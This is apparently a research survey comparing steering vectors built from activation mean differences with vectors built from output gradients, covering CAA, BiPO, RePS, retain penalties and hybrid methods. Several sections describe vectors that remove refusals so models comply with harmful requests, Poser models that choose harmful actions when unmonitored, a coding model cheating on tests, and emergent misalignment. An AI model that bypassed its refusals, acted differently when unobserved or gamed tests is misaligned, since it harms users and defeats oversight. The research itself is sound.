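# Steering directions from output gradients and from activation differences

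## Two ways to find a direction in a model's activations

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, processes them in stages, and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's own numbers at one of the intermediate stages. A suitable vector might make the model flatter the user less or refuse more requests. Researchers use steering to control models and to test ideas about what their internal numbers represent.

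One way to find a steering vector is to run the model on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that lack it, average the internal state over each group, and subtract one average from the other. The other way is to choose an output and use calculus to work out which change to the internal state would make that output more likely. Both methods produce a vector of the same dimension for the same place in the model, so a user can swap one for the other. But the two vectors may point in different directions, and either may disturb things the user wanted to keep. The practical question is which kind produces the wanted change with less damage elsewhere.

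### Activations and the residual stream

Today's main language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running vector as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, leaving out normalisation steps,

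$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The value of $h_\ell$ at one token is that token's activation at layer $\ell$. It consists of a few hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

Single entries of this vector have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions, which can combine many entries. They usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to some direction $\phi$. Under this hypothesis, the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding $\phi$ to the activation makes the output express it more. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation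 that fails in some settings. It also combines a claim about reading a concept from the activations with a claim about changing the output, and a direction that works well for reading the concept may work badly for changing the output.

### Adding a direction and projecting one out

The commoner intervention is addition:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the strength, also called the multiplier or coefficient. A negative $\alpha$ steers the model away from the behaviour. The model then runs its remaining layers on the altered activation. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) unrolls these layers to write the final residual stream as a sum of three terms: the original activation at the steered layer, $\alpha v$, and everything the later layers add in response to their changed input. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the second term, but the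 third need not grow in proportion because the later layers are not linear.

The alternative is to project a direction out, which researchers also call directional ablation. With $r$ scaled to length one,

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot r)\,r.$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $r = (1, 0)$, projecting out $r$ gives $(0, 4)$, which removes the part of the activation along $r$ and leaves the rest unchanged. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a refusal direction to make a model refuse and projects it out to stop the model refusing. Projection removes however much of the direction each token's activation contains, whereas addition shifts every activation by the same amount. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) considers this a weakness of addition, because the shift doesn't depend on how much of the behaviour the model already shows in that context.

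### The mean-difference direction

Suppose the target is corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes from one's developers. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, give an example question which asks the model whether it consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. Option A is to consent and option B is to decline. The researcher makes two prompts from this question, identical except that one ends with the letter A and the other with the letter B. The model processes both, and the researcher records the activation at the answer letter each time and subtracts the second from the first. Averaging over a whole dataset of such pairs gives the mean-difference direction:

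$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(x_i, y_i^{+}) - h_\ell(x_i, y_i^{-})\right],$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i^{+}$ the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_i^{-}$ the answer that shows its opposite.

The pairing cancels whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the topic of the question, but not the difference between the letters A and B. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore randomised which letter stood for the target behaviour, so that "A minus B" and "B minus A" should roughly cancel out over the dataset.

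Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, is the standard form of the method. Panickssery and colleagues compute the vector as above and add it at every token position after the user's prompt. Extracting the vector needs little compute because it takes only forward passes, which are runs of the model from input to output. Turner and colleagues' earlier Activation Addition used a single pair of prompts. One can also average over any set of examples with the property and any set without it, even if the examples don't form matched pairs. If no natural opposite exists, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) suggests subtracting the average over the full dataset. The names difference-in-means and DiffMean cover all these versions.

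There is a precise sense in which this vector is the best available. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, look for the fixed shift $v$ that brings negative activations as close as possible to their positive partners, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $v = \mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$, the mean difference. This vector is optimal for making one set of activations resemble another, but the objective doesn't include the model's output. Whether the text changes as intended depends on how the later layers process the shift.

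### The gradient of an output score

A gradient-derived direction starts from the model's output. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it assigns probabilities. For the slang question, a natural measure of corrigibility is the output score $s$, defined as the logit of A minus the logit of B. With the prompt fixed, $s$ is a function of the activation $h$ at the chosen layer and token, because the remaining layers compute $s$ from $h$.

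The gradient $\nabla_h s$ is a vector with one entry for each entry of $h$. Each entry gives the rate at which the score would rise if that number rose slightly and the others stayed put. For a small step $\varepsilon$ along any vector $v$,

$$s(h + \varepsilon v) \approx s(h) + \varepsilon\,\nabla_h s \cdot v.$$

Of all small steps of the same length, the one along the gradient raises the score most. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines this gradient for pairs of answer letters. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, computes every entry of the gradient in one backward pass from the output to the activation.

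The gradient approximation is accurate only near the current activations because the later layers are nonlinear. The gradient therefore differs between prompts and changes as the activations move along it. Averaging it over many prompts gives a single vector, the local gradient direction. The other gradient-based method trains an optimised steering vector, adjusting it step by step until adding it to the activations produces the target output.

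The mean-difference direction describes how activations differ when a property is present, while the gradient describes which changes to the activations would change the output. If the examples of consent also share an incidental trait, such as a more agreeable tone, the mean difference will include that trait even if nothing later in the model uses it to choose between A and B.

The two ideas met well before anyone steered a chatbot. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to know whether an image classifier relied on stripes to recognise zebras. They obtained a "striped" direction $v_C$ from the activations of example images, took the gradient of the zebra logit at the same layer, and multiplied them:

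$$S = \nabla_h s_{\text{zebra}} \cdot v_C.$$

A positive $S$ means that a small step in the striped direction raises the zebra score. The same product, computed with a mean-difference direction in a language model, predicts to first order how much adding that direction will change a chosen output.

### Linear probes

The striped direction came from a classifier, which is a third way to obtain a vector. A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Alain and Bengio introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a network contains. The probe uses a weight vector $w$ to compute a score $w^\top h$, usually with a constant added. Training adjusts $w$ so that positive examples score higher than negative ones. For long inputs, the probe must combine information across tokens, and the basic version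 in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages the score over all of them.

To steer with a probe, one adds its weight vector $w$ to the activation. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares the two methods on the same positive and negative samples. DiffMean subtracts the averages, while the probe minimises cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong or underconfident classification. Im and Li show that if the probe's weights start at zero, the first training step moves them roughly along the mean difference. Later steps can move them away from it, towards whatever combination of entries best separates the two sets.

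Training a probe also uses gradients, but they are gradients of the probe's classification error and don't involve the language model's output. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that an accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. That may be enough for a monitor that only has to detect something, but steering works only if the later layers respond to the direction.

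### Measuring side effects

A side effect is any change that steering causes in a property it was not meant to change. No single test can detect all such changes, so researchers combine several.

The most familiar measure is accuracy on unrelated tasks. Panickssery and colleagues sampled ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and recorded the average probability that the steered model gave to the right answer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses a stricter test that limits the loss of accuracy to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A steering strength qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stays within the limit on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense). Raj then checks the chosen settings on two benchmarks that were not used to choose them, GSM8K (math problems)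 and WikiText-2 (ordinary prose).

Steering can make a model's prose much less fluent without lowering its multiple-choice accuracy, so fluency needs a separate measure. One option is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. Another is a grade from a second language model. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a paper on models that generate text by diffusion, plots such grades against steering strength, along with a classifier's confidence that the target attribute is present.

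KL divergence is more sensitive than either. It compares the next-token probabilities $P$ of the unsteered model with the probabilities $Q$ of the steered one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If steering moves two equally likely tokens to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51 with natural logarithms. On prompts unrelated to the target, the ideal value is close to zero. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) uses the divergence between off-target distributions to measure how well steering preserves other concepts. The drawback is that harmless changes in wording increase the divergence just as new errors do.

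The last side effect is spillover into related behaviours. Raj steers one behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and measures how another changes, such as refusal or a stated wish to survive. Spillover can matter more than a slightly lower exam score, since a user who wants less flattery may not want a model that refuses more.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

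The length, or norm, of a mean-difference vector depends on how far apart the two sets of activations lie, while the length of a gradient depends on how steeply the score responds to changes in the activations and has different units. Adding each vector with $\alpha = 1$ would therefore compare two arbitrary sizes. Norm matching scales the vectors to equal length so that only their direction differs. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves its CAA vectors at their natural length in most experiments but rescales every vector to the average CAA norm when it compares extraction methods. Gao and colleagues average normalised gradients, then scale the result to the length of the CAA vector.

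Vectors of equal length can have very different effects at different layers, because the scale of the residual stream changes with depth. A vector of length 5 is a large change where activations typically have length 10 and a small one where they have length 200. Raj therefore reports strength as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of an unsteered activation at that layer. Layers may also differ in content. Tan and colleagues expect each one to hold a different level of abstraction, and they try every layer on validation data, then keep the best one fixed. If a comparison gave one method its best layer and the other an arbitrary one, the result would mostly reflect the difference between layers.

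Even when two directions have the same norm, one can steer harder than the other. A gradient direction points where the score is most responsive, so at equal length it may move the target further, and any extra side effects may come from that stronger push. To compare damage, it is more informative to set each method's strength so that both change the target equally, and then compare what else moved. One can also match side effects and compare the change in the target. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, do this for steering directions and control directions, matching them on off-target KL divergence. Im and Li fix the layer and location but let each method use whichever multiplier does best on validation data. That is a fair comparison of target effect, but it doesn't compare side effects unless someone measures them at the chosen settings.

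## How output gradients are turned into steering vectors

Each gradient is specific to one prompt and one activation, but a user wants a single vector that works on new prompts. Methods for turning gradients into such a vector differ in which output they differentiate, how they combine prompts, and how many gradient steps they take.

### Averaging local gradients

The cheapest method computes one gradient per prompt and stops there. Gao and colleagues apply it to questions about social norms, which a model answers with a letter standing for "taboo", "normal" or "expected". The procedure has four steps:

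1. Run the model on a training prompt up to the position just before the answer, and take the logit of the target letter minus the logit of the letter it should replace.
2. Backpropagate this difference to the activation at that position, in a layer about three quarters of the way through the model.
3. Divide the resulting gradient $g_i$ by its length.
4. Average over the training prompts, rescale the average to the length of the mean-difference vector, and keep the result fixed for all tests.

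In symbols,

$$v = \lVert v_{\text{CAA}}\rVert\,\frac{\bar g}{\lVert \bar g\rVert}, \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert}.$$

The third step, normalisation, stops prompts with large gradients from dominating the average. If two prompts have gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, their plain average is $(5, 0.5)$, which points almost entirely along the first axis. After normalisation, the average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and both prompts count equally.

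Averaging also loses information, because gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. So in addition to averaging, Gao and colleagues stack the normalised gradients as the rows of a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find between 2 and 16 directions that together capture at least 90% of the squared length of the gradients on validation prompts. They use these directions to split a mean-difference vector into a part that locally changes the choice of letter and a remainder that doesn't. They don't steer with the directions alone.

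A local gradient's usefulness is limited by the score it is computed from. A vector that raises the logit of the letter C may also raise it in questions where C stands for something else. Most of the trained vectors below are optimized using the probability of a whole response instead.

### Training a vector on target text

An optimised steering vector starts from a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The model's weights stay frozen, and the only thing that training changes is the vector $v$, which the researcher adds to the activations at one layer $\ell$. The usual loss is the cross-entropy of the target response:

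$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\ h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + v\right).$$

At every position the model sees the correct earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, whatever it would have written itself. The loss falls as the steered model gives the target tokens higher probabilities. Training is a short loop:

1. Set $v$ to zero or to small random numbers.
2. Run the frozen model on the prompt and target with $v$ added, and compute $\mathcal{L}(v)$.
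3. Backpropagate the loss to $v$.
4. Update $v \leftarrow v - \eta\,\nabla_v\mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and return to step 2.

This loop includes the local gradient as a special case. The same $v$ is added at every steered position $i$, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at those positions, $\nabla_v\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \nabla_{h_i}\mathcal{L}$. If $v$ starts at zero and the update is plain gradient descent, the first step moves along the local gradient direction for the log probability of the target. Later steps recompute the gradient at the shifted activations, so $v$ can change direction. Most papers use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so even the first step only roughly follows the local gradient.

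The method goes back to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), who tested in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* whether adding one vector could make an unchanged model produce any chosen sentence. They trained a separate vector for each sentence on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. At test time the model received only a start marker and the vector. When they added the vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12, the model reproduced the sentences exactly, scoring 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. Adding it to the input embeddings gave a score of 34, and adding it just before the output gave 7.

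Subramani and colleagues also trained eight vectors from different random starts for each of 64 sentences from books. For 63 of the sentences, all eight vectors worked. The vectors for one sentence were close together but not identical, and their average worked almost as well as any of them. So several vectors can reach the target equally well, and the loss doesn't penalise those that disturb other behaviour more.

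The same paper includes an early combination of the two approaches this report compares. The researchers trained vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative review sentences, subtracted one group's average vector from the other's, and used the difference to change sentiment. At strength 2, this changed "the taste is excellent!" to "the taste is unpleasant." At strength 1.5, the output was a loop of "bitter taste is bitter taste".

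Later work replaces the single sentence with many prompts and responses and sums the loss over them, which gives one vector for a general behaviour. The speech recognition paper *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) trains vectors for all layers of a frozen speech model at once, with correct transcripts as the targets. The vectors start at zero and train for 500 steps, which was more than enough. The researchers measure the error rate on validation recordings every 33 steps and keep the vectors with the lowest error rate. The learning rate depends on the size of the model's activations. It is 0.05 for HuBERT, whose activations are large, and 0.001 for Wav2vec 2.0. If the rate is too low, the vector stays too small to have any effect.

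The vector's strength is harder to choose. In early work, researchers trained the vector at a fixed strength of 1, but Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that this doesn't produce effective vectors. The common remedy is to try a range of strengths after training, which requires hundreds of sampled responses for each new vector. Bao and colleagues instead train the strength together with the direction.

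Changing the strength of a trained vector can adjust how much a model shows a behavior. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vector to make Llama-3.1-70B behave more like a companion, and applied it at five strengths from −1 to +1. In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose linearly with strength, while ratings of coherence showed no significant trend.

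### Bi-directional preference optimisation

Cross-entropy raises the probability of a good response without using the response it should replace, whereas preference objectives use both. The first influential preference objective for steering vectors was BiPO (bi-directional preference optimisation). Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* because they distrusted activation differences.

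Cao and colleagues objected to how CAA records its activations at the answer letter. CAA assumes that once the model has read that letter, it is in the state that goes with the behaviour. They tested this by letting the model continue writing. In one question, the user has found buried gold and asks whether to keep it secretly (A) or tell the authorities (B). The researchers appended A and added the CAA vector for wealth-seeking, but Llama-2-7b-chat still wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth. The recorded activation came from text that the model had read but would not follow, so the difference between two such activations may reflect little of how the model generates text.

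BiPO trains on complete responses instead. Each example has a question $q$, a response $r_T$ that shows the target behaviour and a response $r_O$ that shows its opposite. For any response $r$, let

$$R_v(r) = \log\frac{p(r \mid q;\ h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + v)}{p(r \mid q)}.$$

This is positive if the vector makes the response more likely than it was in the original model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(d\,\beta\,\big[R_{dv}(r_T) - R_{dv}(r_O)\big]\Big)\right],$$

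where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. For each batch of examples, the algorithm draws $d$ at random as $+1$ or $-1$. When $d = 1$, it adds the vector and trains it to favour $r_T$ over $r_O$. When $d = -1$, it subtracts the vector and trains for the reverse preference. One vector thus learns to work in both directions. Apart from $d$, the formula comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for fine-tuning a whole model on pairs of better and worse responses.

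GPT-4 rated open-ended answers from 1 to 4 for how far they showed a behaviour. The average for power-seeking was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the BiPO vector added and 1.2 with it subtracted. Across four such personas, scores covered a wider range with BiPO than with CAA. The gap was largest on harmful requests. The model answered 73% of them with the BiPO vector, but none with the CAA vector or without steering. Subtracting the BiPO vector as a defence against adversarial suffixes, strings of text that trick a model into complying, reduced the attacks' success rate from 16% to zero. Subtracting the CAA vector left it at 16%.

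The two methods in this comparison differ in their data as well as their algorithm, because CAA used answer letters and BiPO used full responses. A third method in the paper subtracts activations on free-form text, and it also failed to make the model answer harmful requests. This suggests that the data format is not the whole explanation, although the third method also chose its layer by a different rule. In a check for side effects, MMLU accuracy stayed between 45.4% and 46.0% with the four persona vectors at strengths of −1 and +1, compared with 45.9% without steering. The check did not include the vector for harmful requests, and it could not detect a loss of fluency.

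Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried a version of BiPO on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. Its vectors initially beat prompting, raising scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by more than ten points. After an update to the models, ordinary prompting improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and the researchers called their result largely negative. They also doubted that TruthfulQA measures truthfulness.

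### Preference steering without a reference model

BiPO scores every response relative to the original model. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this limits the vector's effect when the target is something the original model would almost never write, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. The paper instead proposes reference-free preference steering (RePS), which compares the two responses under the steered model alone.

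Let $y^c$ be a response that contains the target concept and $y$ an ordinary response to the same instruction $x$. RePS computes one preference score with the vector added and another with the concept removed:

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y^c|}\log p_{\text{add}}(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{\text{add}}(y \mid x),$$

$$\Delta^{-} = \frac{\beta^{-}}{|y|}\log p_{\text{null}}(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^c|}\log p_{\text{null}}(y^c \mid x).$$

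The loss is $-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(\Delta^{+}) + \log\sigma(\Delta^{-})]$. Dividing by the lengths $|y|$ and $|y^c|$ keeps long responses from counting for more than short ones. The weight $\beta^{+}$ equals $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y^c \mid x)$ in the original model, or 1 if that is larger, and $\beta^{-}$ is the same quantity with the two responses exchanged. If the ordinary response has a log probability of −40 and the concept response −100, $\beta^{+}$ is 60, and training mainly raises the probability of the unlikely concept response. The original model still sets the weights, but the loss no longer measures how far the steered model has moved from it.

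The two scores also use different interventions. For $\Delta^{+}$, the algorithm adds the vector at a random positive strength. For $\Delta^{-}$, it removes the vector's direction, but only from activations that contain a positive amount of it:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\max(0,\ h\cdot v)}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v.$$

BiPO would subtract the vector from every token, including those where the concept is absent. Sampling a different strength at each step is meant to produce a vector that works over a range of strengths, and Wu and colleagues report that it also makes training much more stable. They sampled strengths for the cross-entropy objective too, to make the comparison fair.

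RePS requires pairs of responses to the same instruction, one that contains the concept and one that doesn't. The researchers used 72 pairs per concept and had GPT-4o mini write the responses that contain the concept. RePS steered Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters better than cross-entropy training did.

### Vectors from a single example

In *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) trained each vector on a single prompt. They wanted a method for cases where a deceptive model misbehaves only on rare inputs that nobody has found. A researcher can't collect examples of that misbehaviour and average their activations, but can take an ordinary prompt, write down the bad answer, and train a vector that makes the model give it.

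They used three objectives. Promotion is the cross-entropy loss above. Suppression lowers the probability of an unwanted response $y$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}^{-}(v) = -\sum_t \log\big(1 - p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $p_v$ is the steered model. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to this loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.1. Mixed steering promotes one response and suppresses another.

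The first test used Poser, a collection of models in which half choose a harmful action whenever the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. Dunefsky and Cohan took one of these models and trained each vector on a single prompt where it behaved well. Adding the best vector switched the model to the harmful action on 93.4% of the prompts where it had behaved well. Subtracting it produced the harmless action on 83.4% of the prompts where the model had behaved badly. The Poser paper had tested CAA, also using only prompts where the model behaved well, and the resulting vector made the model choose the harmful action whether it was added or subtracted.

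The second test was refusal. Of 24 vectors for Gemma-2-2B-it, each trained on a different prompt or objective, the best made the model comply with 96.9% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test set. Only three of the 24 passed 70%. A single example can therefore be enough, but it usually isn't, and reporting the best of 24 test results overstates how well a typical vector works. Checking outputs on a few validation prompts helps. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers tuned one vector this way before testing it, and it reached 93.1%. Starting the model's answer with "Here's a step-by-step" reached only 30%, so the vector did more than make the model begin its answer compliantly.

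A third experiment shows that removing a target string can leave the behaviour behind it in place. When Gemma's answer is prefilled with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to write "Just kidding!" and correct itself. Both CAA and the one-example vectors removed "Just kidding!" and similar phrases, but the model still switched to the correct facts without warning.

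Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, extended the method to a set of examples. They wanted to stop a coding model, Qwen3.5-27B, from cheating on tests that it could not pass honestly. Their training set has 108 passages in which the model commits itself to a cheat. Each serves as a response to suppress, and comes with six short honest alternatives to promote. One vector has to work for all of them:

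$$J(v) = \sum_{\text{suppress}}\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{L}^{-} - c\big)^2 + \sum_{\text{promote}}\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{L}^{+} - c\big)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ is the promotion loss and $c$ is its target level. Once the loss on a response falls below $c$, that response stops influencing the vector. Without this limit, training could keep lowering the loss on a few easy responses until the model became incoherent.

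Meek and colleagues also train the vector under the conditions in which they use it. They train one version with ordinary addition and another with a cap, which changes an activation only if its projection on the vector exceeds a threshold. Mean-difference vectors built from the same transcripts were easier to make. The optimised vectors needed a second round of labelling, because some passages marked as cheating only showed the model considering a cheat and then rejecting it. They also needed shortened prompts, because the full transcripts, at roughly 80,000 tokens each, were too long to train on.

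### Penalising changes elsewhere

A vector that generalises well from one example can also have unwanted effects on other prompts. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky applied a one-example vector to unrelated open-ended questions and found that it made harmful answers more likely. None of the losses described so far penalises this, because they include no prompts on which the output should stay the same.

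A retain penalty supplies them. The general form is

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(v) + \lambda\ \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_v(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term can be any of the losses above. The second measures how much the vector changes the model's next-token probabilities on a set of retain prompts $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$, which the algorithm runs with and without the vector at each training step. If the second term's weight $\lambda$ is too low, side effects remain, and if it is too high, the vector hardly steers. A mean-difference direction can't include such a term because its formula doesn't involve the model's output.

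*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the retain penalty to find a direction that controls refusal. Projecting this direction out should make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. The penalty is meant to keep the same operation from changing the model's responses to harmless requests.

The penalty sometimes has to steer training away from the solution it would otherwise find. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, models trained without a penalty to give bad medical advice also became misaligned on other subjects. Adding a KL penalty on those subjects produced steering vectors and small weight changes that affected only medical advice. The conference version, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, finds that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. A reader's comment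 on the LessWrong copy of the post suggests that this is because a narrow vector works only if the model correctly detects that a question is medical, and each failure adds a lot to the cross-entropy loss. A vector that makes the model bad everywhere doesn't depend on this detection.

Other versions change what the penalty measures. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) starts from an existing steering vector that has weakened a model's refusals, and looks for the part of it to remove. A full KL penalty might also block the intended effect, so the method counts only a set $S$ of tokens that typically signal a refusal:

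$$D_S(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_{s \in S} p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

With $p$ as the unsteered model and $q$ as the steered one, this quantity is positive when steering makes refusal tokens less likely and can be negative when it makes them more likely. The method penalises lost refusals on harmful prompts and extra refusals on harmless ones, while a third term preserves the full output distribution on prompts where steering should act. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* also sets limits on how much of the steering effect may be lost and how many false refusals may appear, and it adjusts the weights during training to stay within those limits instead of using a fixed $\lambda$.

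*OPIUM* compares internal representations instead of output probabilities. It optimises a new vector so that representations in later layers match those produced by the original vector on one set of prompts, and those produced by a safer reference on the prompts where the original caused problems.

All these penalties preserve the model's behavior only on the kinds of prompts that the retain prompts cover. A vector trained not to change the model's answers to medical and legal questions may still change its poetry.

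### Hybrid methods

Some methods use output gradients to help choose the data, then compute the steering direction from a difference in activations.

In GrAInS, gradients choose tokens. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GrAInS*, begin with the log probability of a preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one, and call this $f$. They then measure how much each input token contributes to $f$ with integrated gradients. This technique replaces the input embeddings $x$ with a neutral baseline $\tilde{x}$, moves back to the real input in small steps, and averages the gradient along the way:

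$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - \tilde{x}_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\tilde{x} + a(x - \tilde{x})\big)}{\partial x_j}\,da.$$

A single gradient at the real input can be misleadingly small when the model is already confident. The average gradient along the path is less prone to this. The researchers approximate the integral with five steps. They mask the three tokens that push the model most strongly towards the preferred response and record how the last token's activation changes in each layer. They repeat this for the three tokens that push it most strongly towards the dispreferred response. They summarise each set of changes over 50 examples by its first principal component, the direction along which the changes vary most, and subtract one component from the other to get the steering vector.

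Nguyen and colleagues report that CAA lowers Llama-3.1-8B's performance on MMLU by 17.78%, while GrAInS lowers it by only 0.12%. Part of this gap may come from rescaling rather than from gradients. GrAInS rescales every steered activation to its original length, which prevents the vector from pushing activations to unusual sizes.

Input optimisation uses gradients to find text that reproduces the effect of an existing steering vector. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) builds an ordinary mean-difference vector from instructions and answers in German and their English counterparts. He then searches for a string that, when placed after a prompt, produces the same activations as adding the vector. At each step, the algorithm uses the gradient with respect to the token embeddings to choose a batch of promising token replacements, tries them, and keeps the one that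 brings the activations closest to the target across four layers. For German, the string reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models. Someone who can only type into a chat window could therefore steer a model with such a string, although finding it still requires access to a model's internals.

The third hybrid uses gradients to weight the examples. A mean difference counts every example equally, even those that barely express the concept. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, score each example by how much training on it would strengthen the concept. They start from prompts with two possible completions, such as a view from a window that ends in either "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". The gradient of the difference in log probability, this time with respect to the model's weights $\theta$, shows which changes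 to the weights would favour giraffes. They normalise these gradients and average them to get $q$. The influence of an example $z$ is then

$$I(z) = -\,q^{\top}(G + \mu I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the model's ordinary training loss on $z$. The matrix $G$ describes how strongly the model's predictions react to each change in the weights, and $\mu$ keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the contribution of changes that would disturb the model broadly. An example scores highly if it would strengthen the concept with little change to anything else.

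Dixon and colleagues compute the scores separately for each layer and convert them to positive weights that sum to one. A temperature setting controls how the weight is spread, from all of it on the top-scoring example to an equal share for every example. They use these weights to fit a map that moves each entry $a$ of a neutral activation to $\alpha a + \beta$, so that neutral activations resemble those of the concept examples. If $\alpha$ stayed at 1, the map would add a weighted mean difference. The method outperformed earlier maps of this kind, which weight all examples equally.

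### What each method needs

The methods differ greatly in how much compute they need, mainly because optimising a vector takes a forward and a backward pass for every example at every training step.

| Method | Examples | Target text | Backward passes | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Contrast pairs, or two sets | None beyond the examples | None | Layer, strength |
| Local gradient | Prompts | Two answers to compare | One per prompt | Layer, strength |
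| Cross-entropy training | Prompts | One response per prompt | One per example per step | Layer, learning rate, number of steps, strength |
| BiPO | Questions | Target and opposite response | As above | As above, plus $\beta$ |
| RePS | Instructions | Response with and without the concept | As above, for two interventions | As above, plus the range of strengths to sample |
| One-example training | One prompt | A response to promote, suppress or both | One per step | As for cross-entropy, plus a check on validation prompts |
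| Retain penalty (added to a trained vector) | Prompts where the output should stay the same | None; the unsteered output serves as the target | Extra ones at each step | $\lambda$ or explicit limits |
| GrAInS | About 50 prompts | Preferred and dispreferred response | About five per example | Number of tokens to mask, strength |
| Input optimisation | Contrast pairs, plus prompts for the search | None; target activations replace it | One or more per search step | Layers, length of the string, strength of the vector |
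| Influence weighting | Concept and neutral examples | Prompts with two completions | One per example and completion pair, plus an estimate of $G$ | Temperature, strength |

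## What the mathematics predicts about side effects

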